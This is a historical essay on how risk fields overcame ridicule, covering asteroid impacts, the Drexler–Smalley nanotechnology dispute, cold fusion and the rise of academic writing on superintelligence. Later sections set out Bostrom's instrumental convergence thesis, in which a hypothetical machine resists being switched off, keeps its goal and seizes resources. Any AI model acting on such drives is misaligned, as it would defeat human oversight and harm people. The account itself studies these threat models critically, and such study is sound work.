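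In January 2003 the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD) brought scientists and officials together at Frascati, near Rome, to discuss asteroid risks. Stefan Michalowski of the OECD called "the giggle factor" the biggest barrier they faced, according to *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists* (Lyman, 2003). He said "we call" it that, so people in the field were probably already using the phrase. The measures discussed at Frascati were quite ordinary. Countries would work out how a tsunami from an ocean impact might affect their coasts, draw up evacuation plans and help pay for the search for dangerous asteroids.

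People who laugh at a danger don't have to argue that it is unreal, so they leave no argument to refute, but their laughter can still make others reluctant to be associated with the subject. An official who funds asteroid defense has to explain it to colleagues, and a young scientist who works on it may worry about the next job application. If enough of them stay away, little research appears, and skeptics can then accurately point out that there is hardly any.

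Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist in Colorado, wrote in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) that a former head of space science at NASA had deliberately played down the impact hazard, and that the US disaster relief agency had taken no serious interest in it. He did not say that either feared ridicule. Officials may have ignored the danger only because it was unfamiliar, since no large impact had happened in recorded history.

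### How asteroid researchers made their case

A few scientists had seen the danger early. The Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote in 1941 about what would happen if an asteroid a few miles wide hit the Earth, and in 1973 Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate, suggested that impacts might explain mass extinctions. Other scientists did not pursue these ideas. In the late 1960s an engineering class at MIT worked out what to do if the asteroid Icarus were heading for the Earth, but Chapman wrote that the study "led nowhere". During the 1970s the subject appeared mostly in the work of novelists such as Arthur C. Clarke and in a bad film called *Meteor*.

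The study of craters changed this. Eugene Shoemaker, a geologist, established that an impact had made Meteor Crater in Arizona, which settled a long argument about whether such craters were volcanic. Spacecraft then photographed craters on Mars and Mercury. Scientists used rocks from the Apollo missions to date parts of the Moon's surface, then counted the craters there to calculate how often impacts happen. Chapman (2004), in *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*, reported that the average impact rate had varied by little more than a factor of two over the past 3.5 billion years.

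In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and their colleagues argued that an asteroid about six miles wide had killed the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a layer of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, in rocks at Gubbio in Italy. The next year NASA sponsored a workshop on the present danger from asteroids. Astronomers then knew of only 18 that came near the Earth, but by February 2004 they knew of nearly 2,670. The Spaceguard Survey, a network of telescopes, found most of the new ones. NASA had committed it in 1998 to finding 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer across.

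In 1994 astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. The largest fragments struck with roughly the energy of an impact that could end civilization on Earth. They left black patches in Jupiter's atmosphere that lasted for months, several of them bigger than Earth. Scientists could check their models against the result, and the collision showed that large impacts still happen.

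Chapman wrote in 2001 that the danger from impacts had been "once the purview of science fiction" but was now widely accepted as a serious hazard. A British government task force had reached that conclusion the year before. Yet Michalowski was still complaining about the giggle factor in 2003, despite the evidence that the danger was real. Chapman thought in 1998 that fiction was also helping, because two blockbuster films about impacts were beginning to make people consider the danger more seriously.

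### Expected deaths from a large impact

The researchers' most useful argument was a multiplication. In 2001 Chapman, in *Impact lethality and risks in today's world*, put the chance of an impact by an asteroid more than 1.5 kilometers wide at about one in several hundred thousand per year, and thought that it might kill a quarter of the world's people. With a population of about 6 billion, that is 1.5 billion deaths. If "several hundred thousand" means 300,000, the average works out as follows:

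1/300,000 per year × 1,500,000,000 deaths = 5,000 deaths per year

With 500,000 instead, the average is 3,000 deaths a year. Chapman compared the average with the tolls from floods, earthquakes and airliner crashes, all of which governments spend money to prevent. Smaller asteroids hit more often but add far fewer deaths. In *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society*, written for the Frascati meeting, Chapman (2003) gave a 300-meter object a 0.2 percent chance of striking in a century and estimated that it might kill a million people, an average of about 20 deaths a year.

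No actual year matches the average, because almost every year has no such deaths and one very rare year would have more than a billion. The average is also a rough estimate. In his 1998 history, Chapman wrote of hundreds of deaths a year, about a tenth of what his 2001 figures imply. Astronomers knew the frequency of impacts fairly well but were much less sure how many people would die in the darkness and famine that might follow one.

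The survey then reduced the estimate, because an asteroid no longer counts as a near-term threat once astronomers have calculated its orbit and found that it will miss the Earth for the next century. Chapman expected the average to fall to about 150 deaths a year when Spaceguard reached its goal, which is between the tolls from shark attacks and car accidents. An official who pays for flood defenses could no longer consistently treat asteroids as a joke, although Chapman wrote in 1998 that many other dangers, mostly from disease, accidents and war, deserved more urgent attention.

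### Drexler's assemblers and Smalley's objections

Drexler was working at MIT's AI laboratory when he published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. The book described molecular assemblers, machines that would build things by positioning reactive molecules precisely. Drexler thought they could make almost anything without pollution and help people colonize the solar system. He also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth, and he named "thinking machines" as a threat in the same sentence.

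Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. He campaigned for a national research program in nanotechnology and believed that Drexler's assemblers were impossible. *Chemical & Engineering News* published four letters between the two men in December 2003. Rudy Baum (2003) introduced them in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

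Smalley had first argued in 2001 that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control each atom. Enough fingers would not fit around a reaction, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbors, so a machine only has to bring the right molecules together in the right position. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes in cells work without fingers.

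Smalley wrote that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon, and that an assembler doing the same job without water would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said conveyors and positioning devices would replace the solvents and random motion of ordinary chemistry, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He referred Smalley to his 1992 technical book for the calculations.

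In the last letter, Smalley granted that a robot arm could make two molecules react by pushing them together, but said it would usually be the wrong reaction. He argued that the atoms have to move along a particular path, which an arm that moves in only a few directions cannot control. He suspected that the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

These objections concern the content of Drexler's proposal and deserved an answer regardless of who made them. Drexler had the better argument about fingers, because Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's point about the short list was harder to answer, because Drexler would have had to show that enough useful reactions work. The exchange ended before he could reply. But Smalley overreached when he said that Drexler, by failing to supply a working strategy, had implicitly agreed that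 the idea could not work.

Other parts of Smalley's last letter had nothing to do with chemistry. He told Drexler that he lived in "a pretend world" and wrote, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 students near Houston. In nearly half of the 30 student essays he read, the writers assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried. Their worry is a reason to speak carefully to children, but it isn't evidence about whether such machines can be built.

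Rudy Baum reported that Smalley also thought talk about the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, went further and said that Smalley had dismissed the dangers because he feared for government funding. The Institute was an opponent, and Smalley may have fully believed his chemical arguments. Whatever his motives, by warning the public off Drexler's ideas he was protecting the field from blame for a technology it was not building. He was also shutting out a rival, which is a form of expulsion.

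Drexler, too, tried to separate his work from science fiction. He traced his program back to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman and compared it to the calculations about nuclear chain reactions that preceded the Manhattan Project. He also asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review of the idea, but Smalley did not mention the request in his closing letter.

### Who kept the name "nanotechnology"

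Drexler wrote that he had introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s to describe work based on assemblers. By 2003 people were using it for all kinds of research on very small things, and he had started calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing". According to the history of the field that Tao and Varshney summarize, entrepreneurs, service providers and university scientists began to call themselves part of nanotechnology when new resources became available.

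Jones (2011), a physicist, argued in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* that nanotechnology was a theme of science policy and should not count as a new scientific field. If he was right, the name was worth keeping because governments were funding it, and people could use it without sharing a research program with the man who had made it famous. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, similarly treated the exchange of letters as part of a political contest over whose research counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for it.

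The New Atlantis, a magazine that took Drexler's side, complained that a business advocate of nanotechnology dismissed Drexler's "fantasies" while lawmakers believed they were investing in exactly those. On this account, the funded field benefited from Drexler's promises after rejecting him. The lawmakers' motives are hard to know, and many may simply have wanted new industries. Science fiction served as a contrast in this dispute too. Scholars of the dispute often cite Gary Stix's 1996 *Scientific American* article, which was highly critical of Drexler's plans.

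Chapman and his colleagues had no such trouble with their field's name. An astronomer who looked for dangerous asteroids was still doing astronomy, and the search produced orbits that other astronomers could use. In nanotechnology, the people best qualified to check the warnings could lose funding because of them.

### Price's reputation trap

Huw Price is a philosopher of science who helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Existential risks are those that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalled telling the astronomer Martin Rees in 2012 that some of the subjects they wanted to study seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered. They hoped Cambridge's reputation would make it easier for others to take these subjects seriously.

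Price called the problem a reputation trap, a topic that researchers avoid because being seen to take it seriously damages their standing. His example was cold fusion. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a tabletop apparatus. Many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment, but most failed, and within months the claim was both doubtful and disreputable.

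A year after the cold fusion announcement, David Lindley, an editor at *Nature*, wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" might have ended the matter sooner. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, pointed out that Lindley's models of confident dismissal, Lord Kelvin on the age of the Sun and Ernest Rutherford on atomic power, had both been wrong. They also retold a story from the physicist David Goodstein, whose friend Franco Scaramuzzi gave a careful talk in Rome in 1993 about new results that seemed to answer the critics. The senior professors listened politely but, as far as Goodstein could tell, came away with only the sad impression that a fine scientist had not got over his obsession.

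The reasoning inside the trap is circular. Scientists ignore new results on cold fusion because they consider the subject pseudoscience, and they consider it pseudoscience because early attempts to repeat the experiment failed. New results ought to reopen the question, but anyone who examines them risks sharing the subject's bad reputation.

A field can also deserve its bad reputation. Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a skeptical blog post about one of Price's essays, objected that nobody had ever detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce. Price himself was impressed in 2015 by reports about a reactor built by Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer. But by the end of 2017 he had seen evidence from a lawsuit and watched a demonstration, and neither gave him much confidence. In 2019 three physicists judging Price's bets on the subject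 ruled that neither Rossi nor a rival company had shown that their effect was more likely real than not.

The scientists who kept away from Rossi's reactor therefore missed little, but that does not make their reasons good if they had only the name of the field to go on. Messinger and colleagues report that cold fusion has recently received government money in the United States and Europe. Some of them say they work in the field, so they have an interest in how people remember its early critics.

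### "Big bang, low bar"

The judges were more sympathetic to Price's weaker claim that cold fusion deserved attention even if it was probably not real. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) generalized this claim and applied it to AI, arguing that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price took the idea from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who noted that emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart patients because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

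An asteroid impact that would kill 1.5 billion people produces the same average number of deaths as an event that would kill a million if the impact is 1,500 times less likely. Under the rule, an official who prepares for the smaller disaster should also look into the larger one even if it is far less likely, provided that looking could do some good.

The rule seems to let in any story that is frightening enough. If there is no limit to the imagined harm, a storyteller can make up for a lack of evidence by adding more victims. Price saw this problem. In 2015 he asked whether scientists could avoid reputation traps without "opening the floodgates", and said he was not sure.

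The best reply is that the rule only tells people when to investigate, without settling what they should conclude. An investigation usually costs little compared with the harm, and it can lower estimates of the danger, as the telescope surveys did. Not every story qualifies for one. Price wanted people to listen when those with relevant training or experience gave the warning, and for cold fusion he suggested a threshold of 5 percent probability. An invented catastrophe would have no expert support and too little evidence to reach that threshold.

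Both filters have weaknesses. If a reputation trap keeps qualified people away from a topic, few will be available to vouch for it, and the shortage will look like expert judgment against the topic. The probability bar is also much lower for AI than for cold fusion. Price suggested commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very rough guide to acceptable risk. Hardly anyone could know that a new danger is less likely than that. A threshold that low excludes almost nothing, so deciding which dangers to take seriously depends on the judgment of experts.

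Price's rule is a good argument for spending modest sums on research into unlikely disasters. It is a weaker argument for expensive measures, because acting on a false alarm then does serious harm too, and people have to weigh that harm against the harm of ignoring a real danger.

### Mockery and politeness in AI

Asteroid researchers used the phrase "giggle factor" about their own subject. It doesn't seem to have become a standard term in AI, but the reaction is easy to find there too. *Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023) described a White House briefing at which a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth, and the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not suppress her laughter.

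Journalists often joked about AI risk by referring to the Terminator films. When the Cambridge project on existential risk became news, one headline said a "Terminator centre" would open at the university, although the project planned to study many threats to human survival besides machines. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics noted that such stories invariably came with pictures of robot heads with red eyes. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), told an audience that he could hardly appear in a news article "without two pictures of the Terminator", InsideSources reported.

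None of these people was an AI researcher dismissing a colleague. Even the investor Chris Dixon, who asked whether the *New York Times* was serious about the 2009 Asilomar meeting, gave a reason. Gizmodo quoted him as saying that the researchers he knew were embarrassed by how little progress they had made. Finding out whether ridicule affected research requires looking at how researchers treated each other.

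Machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who wrote the *New Scientist* article about the White House briefing, was already worried about extinction when he began his doctorate. He has recalled that other researchers at first openly mocked the idea. By about 2016 most treated it with the same respect as any other research topic, although some remained hostile. When he told people at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would say that this was cool and then describe their own work on, for example, computer vision. If he asked whether they were worried, they usually said no, and that they mostly thought about their own area.

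Krueger found this politeness bizarre. He felt that people were treating him like a member of a cult whose beliefs they would rather not hear about. The professors in Rome had behaved much the same way toward Scaramuzzi. If Krueger read his colleagues correctly, the open mockery had mostly stopped, but they were no more willing to examine the argument than before.

They may have had better reasons for changing the subject. Many researchers thought human-level AI was too far off to matter, as Andrew Ng did when he compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars. Specialists at conferences also often respond politely to work they don't intend to read. Krueger admitted he still did not really know what had been going on in these conversations. He was recalling them about a decade later, and he had reason to notice indifference because he had long wanted his field to take the danger more seriously.

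In 2017, Price's centre held a workshop at which researchers working on AI risk and other subjects described damage to their reputations. The organizers had invited speakers who felt they had experienced this problem, so the workshop could not show how common it was. Better evidence would be grant reviews that rejected a proposal for its topic alone, or a survey of researchers who had considered working on the subject and decided against it. The testimony supports the claim that some AI researchers were ridiculed, but it does not show how much research the ridicule prevented.

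### What asteroids had and AI did not

Asteroid researchers could answer laughter by pointing to craters, the iridium at Gubbio, and the Siberian forests that an explosion flattened in 1908. No machine had ever surpassed humans in all areas, so people who worried about superintelligence in the early 2010s had no past event to point to and could not measure how often such events happen.

They therefore could not repeat Chapman's calculation, because they could imagine the number of deaths but the probability was somebody's judgment. Soares said that a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity would be a very big deal, and most people would agree. But nobody could count anything to find out whether 5 percent was right or a thousand times too high.

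Each orbit that astronomers cataloged settled part of the question of asteroid risk, because an asteroid's orbit does not depend on what people think about it. More searching would not have helped in the same way with AI, where the chance of a disaster depends partly on which machines people decide to build and how carefully they build them. In this respect superintelligence was more like Drexler's assemblers than like asteroids. Nobody had built a superintelligence or an assembler, and the case for taking them seriously rested on arguments about what was possible.

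## Superintelligence in academic philosophy, 2003 to 2014

In the 1990s people mostly discussed superintelligence on mailing lists, on personal websites and in popular books. By 2014 they were also discussing it in philosophy journals, at university institutes and in a book from Oxford University Press. Some people took part in both periods. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, and Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans.

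According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty by 2003. That year the *Philosophical Quarterly* published his argument that people may be living in a computer simulation. The conclusion sounded like the plot of a film, but he argued for it in the way philosophers expect.

### Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge

In 2005 James Martin, a computer entrepreneur who had turned to futurism, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it funded Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, enough to support a few people for three years. Bostrom told Ough that he wanted researchers who could work where there was "not yet a very clear methodology". Although the institute was part of Oxford, its researchers did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual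 academic venues.

Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which covered asteroid impacts and nuclear war as well as more speculative dangers. He also wrote with Yudkowsky, who had no university post. Eric Drexler, whom Smalley and others had pushed out of nanotechnology, joined the institute and stayed until it closed.

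In 2012, Price and Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype. Rees was a former president of the Royal Society, so the subject now had the support of an eminent scientist who had little need to worry about his career prospects.

Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the Future of Humanity Institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024. The institute wrote in its closing statement that its topics had once survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department" and that leading AI companies and government agencies now pursued them. Former staff have written much of the institute's history. Sandberg (2024) warned in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that his account would be neither unbiased nor complete.

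### David Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, had thought about an intelligence explosion since the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in an AI laboratory. In 2009 he spoke about it at the Singularity Summit in New York and then at the City University of New York, where the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard him. Pigliucci wrote on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), that Chalmers "reads too much science fiction" and that this sort of thing gave philosophy a bad name.

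Pigliucci also objected that Chalmers had not defined his terms and had extrapolated from the growth of computing power without knowing what produces intelligence. Chalmers had qualified every premise with "absent defeaters", which Pigliucci took to mean that the predicted event would happen unless something stopped it.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, published a version that met most of these complaints. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

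1. Unless a defeater intervenes, AI will exist within centuries.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, unless a defeater intervenes.
4. So AI++ will exist within centuries or a little longer, unless a defeater intervenes.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Lacking the ability does not count as a defeater, so the conclusion can be false even if there are no defeaters, which is enough to answer the charge that it is trivial. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a deliberate decision not to proceed. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might prevent AI+, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power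 might then build it first.

Chalmers also avoided the early dates that others had predicted. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Yudkowsky had once predicted a singularity by 2021, and Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. He called a prediction that allowed centuries "conservative rather than radical". The longer timescale also made the argument look less like futurism, but it meant that nobody then alive could see the prediction fail.

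Chalmers called the claim that AI will exist the equivalence premise, and gave two arguments for it. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, hold that a simulated brain might lack real understanding or consciousness. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by what a system does.

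The extension premise, the step from AI to AI+, depends on building AI by a method that people can easily improve. Chalmers noted that sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Similarly, simulating a brain more accurately does not make the simulation more intelligent. But people can usually improve a learning algorithm or an ordinary program, and he expected at least one such method to work.

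The amplification premise, from AI+ to AI++, is Good's argument in a more exact form. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the ratio of their intelligence. If every machine in the series can build a successor that is better by at least the factor δ, the series will pass any fixed level. With δ = 1.1, each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator, and 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase:

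1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107

The result depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings an equal gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each gain is instead half the one before, starting at 10 percent, then intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replied that small differences in design ability often have large effects, as the difference between Alan Turing and an average person had on the development of the computer.

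He also tried to avoid relying on a single scale of intelligence. His argument works for any ability, such as programming, that helps a system create other systems with more of that ability, provided that abilities people care about grow along with it. This answers critics who deny that "intelligence" is one thing, but it leaves open how many important abilities would grow with programming.

### Why academics had neglected the subject

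Chalmers noted that academics had written little about the singularity, with a few exceptions such as Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. Good had been an eminent academic, but his 1965 article had attracted little interest. Chalmers suggested that "the highly speculative flavor" of the idea perhaps explained academics' resistance to it, which he called a shame. He offered no evidence about their motives, and his explanation fits either a reputation trap or an honest judgment that there was too little to work with.

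Chalmers numbered his premises in the hope that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which one was false. He acknowledged that people outside universities had discussed the main ideas many times before. He claimed for academic philosophy a subject that futurists had occupied, which is expansion in Gieryn's terms, but he credited them and did not try to drive them out.

### The replies of 2012

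Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalled that he and Chalmers had agreed on a special issue at a party after a consciousness conference in Tucson. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* received enough commentaries for two issues. Chalmers counted 26 in his response, also titled *The Singularity*. By his count, about four wholeheartedly supported the idea that a singularity was likely, about eleven leaned that way or were sympathetic, three were mildly skeptical and seven were firmly skeptical. He thought only three of the seven firm skeptics engaged with his arguments in detail. However, he was judging his own critics, and people who thought the subject absurd had little reason to write.

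One of the three was Drew McDermott, who had chaired the 1984 panel on a coming AI winter. He pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit, and that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers answered that his definitions already required each step to be at least a fixed size, and that he needed extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+. He was right about the form of the argument, but a definition cannot ensure that real steps will be large enough, so there is still reason to doubt that such a series of machines will exist. Chalmers admitted that he had no conclusive argument on this point and regretted that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

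A teacher in Berkeley had given him a parody that shows why the thesis matters. In it, a superteacher is someone who surpasses all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, probably because a teacher who is 10 percent better does not produce pupils who are 10 percent better. A defender of Good's argument has to explain why designing machines is different, and could plausibly start with the limits of the pupils' brains.

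Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who were sympathetic to Chalmers, discussed a problem for his argument from evolution. Intelligence may evolve on only one planet in a trillion, but anyone who asks how often it evolves must live on a planet where it did. We can therefore infer little from human existence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. They thought evidence from other animals could partly solve this problem, since intelligence seems to have evolved separately in octopuses. Chalmers agreed, but decided to treat the evolutionary argument as secondary to the one from simulating brains.

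Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who had long disagreed with Chalmers about consciousness, called Chalmers's article an "exercise of sweet reasonableness" in a passage excerpted in Man Without Qualities' *Chalmers’ Singularity* (2012). In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) wrote that the idea had "the earmarks of an urban legend" and listed Chalmers among its "illustrious converts". He admired the way Chalmers argued but thought the subject distracted from what he saw as the real danger, that people would hand authority to machines that understood nothing.

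### *Singularity Hypotheses*

Also in 2012, the academic publisher Springer released *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor and two colleagues. It included both critics and supporters, with short responses after the chapters. The editors printed the AAAI panel's interim report alongside comments by Vinge and by Itamar Arel, an engineer who thought dismissing human-level machines could prove a historic mistake.

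The argument with McDermott also continued in the book. He had argued that no method of building AI is extendible if, as most computer scientists believed, some problems have no efficient method of solution even though their solutions are easy to check. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute replied in their chapter that an intelligence explosion does not require extendible methods in McDermott's sense. A machine could be far better than people at most problems without being able to solve the hardest cases of every problem. Staff of a small advocacy organization and a Yale computer scientist were disputing a technical point in print, which had rarely happened before.

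### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, an article in the journal *Minds and Machines*, Bostrom (2012) moved from Chalmers's question of whether superintelligence would come to the question of what it would want. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of this skill can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligent machine could therefore care only about calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long.

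Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would often have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. He credited the underlying idea to Steve Omohundro, who wrote about the "basic drives" of AI systems in 2008. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi can calculate more digits if it keeps running, keeps its goal, becomes more intelligent, and acquires better technology and more resources. People might try to switch it off, and they use matter and energy that it could turn into computers.

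The danger Bostrom described therefore requires neither malice nor consciousness. The machine harms people only as a means to something else, and an unconscious program that plans well enough would do the same things, just as a chess program can beat someone without wanting to humiliate them. Malice and consciousness had made the danger look like a story about a robot that wakes up and hates its makers. In 2014 Muehlhauser told a wider audience in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that a future machine probably would not suddenly "wake up" and probably would not be malicious.

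Bostrom contrasted his view with science fiction. He quoted Yudkowsky on old magazine covers that showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had assumed that an alien with a completely different evolutionary history would be attracted to human women. Bostrom argued that people make a similar mistake when they expect a machine to have human motives. On that view, films about killer robots are naive because their robots are too much like people.

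Moral philosophers have a serious objection to the orthogonality thesis, which is that if some things really are right and wrong, a sufficiently intelligent being might discover this and act on it. Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational agent would be moral, whereas David Hume thought that reason alone could not tell anyone what to want. Chalmers leaned toward Hume but was not certain, and he noted that if Kant was right, an intelligence explosion might also bring a "morality explosion".

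Bostrom replied that his thesis does not depend on Hume. Even if full rationality includes morality, a machine could be extremely good at planning without being fully rational in that sense. He borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning his life so that every operation falls on a Tuesday.

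This is a good defense of the claim that such machines are possible, but it does not show that they are likely. An intelligence that could design its own successors may also be able to reflect on its goals, which a mere planner cannot do. A defender can answer that a machine might reflect on its goal and find no reason to give it up.

A more practical objection to the instrumental convergence thesis is that many goals seem modest, so a machine without rivals might need only a few computers. Bostrom imagined a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use more resources to count them again and again, because each check would slightly raise the probability that it had succeeded. This argument works if the machine can get extra resources with almost no effort and always chooses a tiny gain over stopping. A machine that only had to be reasonably sure would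 stop. Bostrom also wrote that expanding might not be worthwhile for machines with poor technology or equally powerful competitors.

Much in Chalmers's and Bostrom's work still sounded like science fiction. Chalmers discussed copying human minds into computers and gave advice on keeping a superintelligence inside a virtual world, including the maxim "No red pills", a reference to *The Matrix*. Bostrom described self-copying probes that colonize much of the observable universe. Both men left out machines that turn malicious or awaken, because their arguments did not need them, but kept the ideas they thought followed from those arguments.

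### The Müller–Bostrom survey

In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher who organized conferences on the theory of AI, asked four groups when they expected a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The groups were participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. In the invitation, reprinted in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), they urged people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided".

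Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI since the 1960s and had given a keynote at the 2011 conference, refused to answer the questionnaire. He told the organizers that it was biased and that any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. In all, 170 people replied, 31 percent of those invited. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of such a machine by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075.

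Participants in the AGI conferences, most of whom had committed themselves to building general intelligence, supplied over 40 percent of the replies. Their response rate was 65 percent, compared with 10 percent for the Greek association. Even so, the groups' median dates for a 50 percent chance fell within ten years of each other: 2040 in the AGI group, 2048 among the philosophers and theorists, and 2050 among the Greek researchers. The larger problem is that the medians leave out the opinions of people like Dreyfus, and nobody knows how many of the 69 percent who did not take part agreed with him.

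Respondents to the survey also estimated how likely the result was to be good or bad for humanity. On average, the most cited authors gave "on balance good" a probability of 40 percent and an existential catastrophe 8 percent. Muehlhauser, who reported these figures to the World Economic Forum, cautioned that AI researchers are not experts at long-term forecasting and had a mixed record. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, later attacked the survey's choice of respondents. The survey still made it harder to say that only novelists and futurists expected human-level machines within a lifetime.

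### *Superintelligence* and its reviewers

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) began as one chapter of a planned work on catastrophic risks. It covered how superintelligence might arise, why it might be disastrous and what people could do about it. Bostrom included his two theses and the survey, and modeled the speed of an intelligence explosion as the effort put into improvement divided by the difficulty of improving further. The book became a bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and in October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee, Ough reports.

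Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, reviewed Bostrom's book for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). He judged that Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people can safely ignore the risks for now. He found the book clearer and more rigorous than earlier work, which had mostly appeared in conference papers, edited collections and journalists' books. He also thought that writers who tried to refute it by listing what current AI could not do had missed the point, since Bostrom argued that making superintelligent machines safe might take decades of preparation.

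Brundage did not think Bostrom had settled whether one project could quickly outstrip all the others. Hanson had objected that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate tasks, so there is no single thing to improve. Katja Grace had found little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine-learning researcher, suspected that growing complexity might limit how intelligent people or machines could become. All three disputed Bostrom's claims without bringing up his profession. Brundage also found Bostrom's policy advice abstract. Bostrom wanted society to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but said little about which technologies he meant or how to do it.

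Brundage's verdict on the null hypothesis is fair if the hypothesis is only that the subject deserves no research. Price's rule implies that a modest chance of disaster is enough to refute that. Bostrom did much less to show how large the chance was. His theses concern what a superintelligence could want and what it would then have reason to do, but the probability that someone will build one with a dangerous goal depends on engineering facts that nobody knew in 2014.

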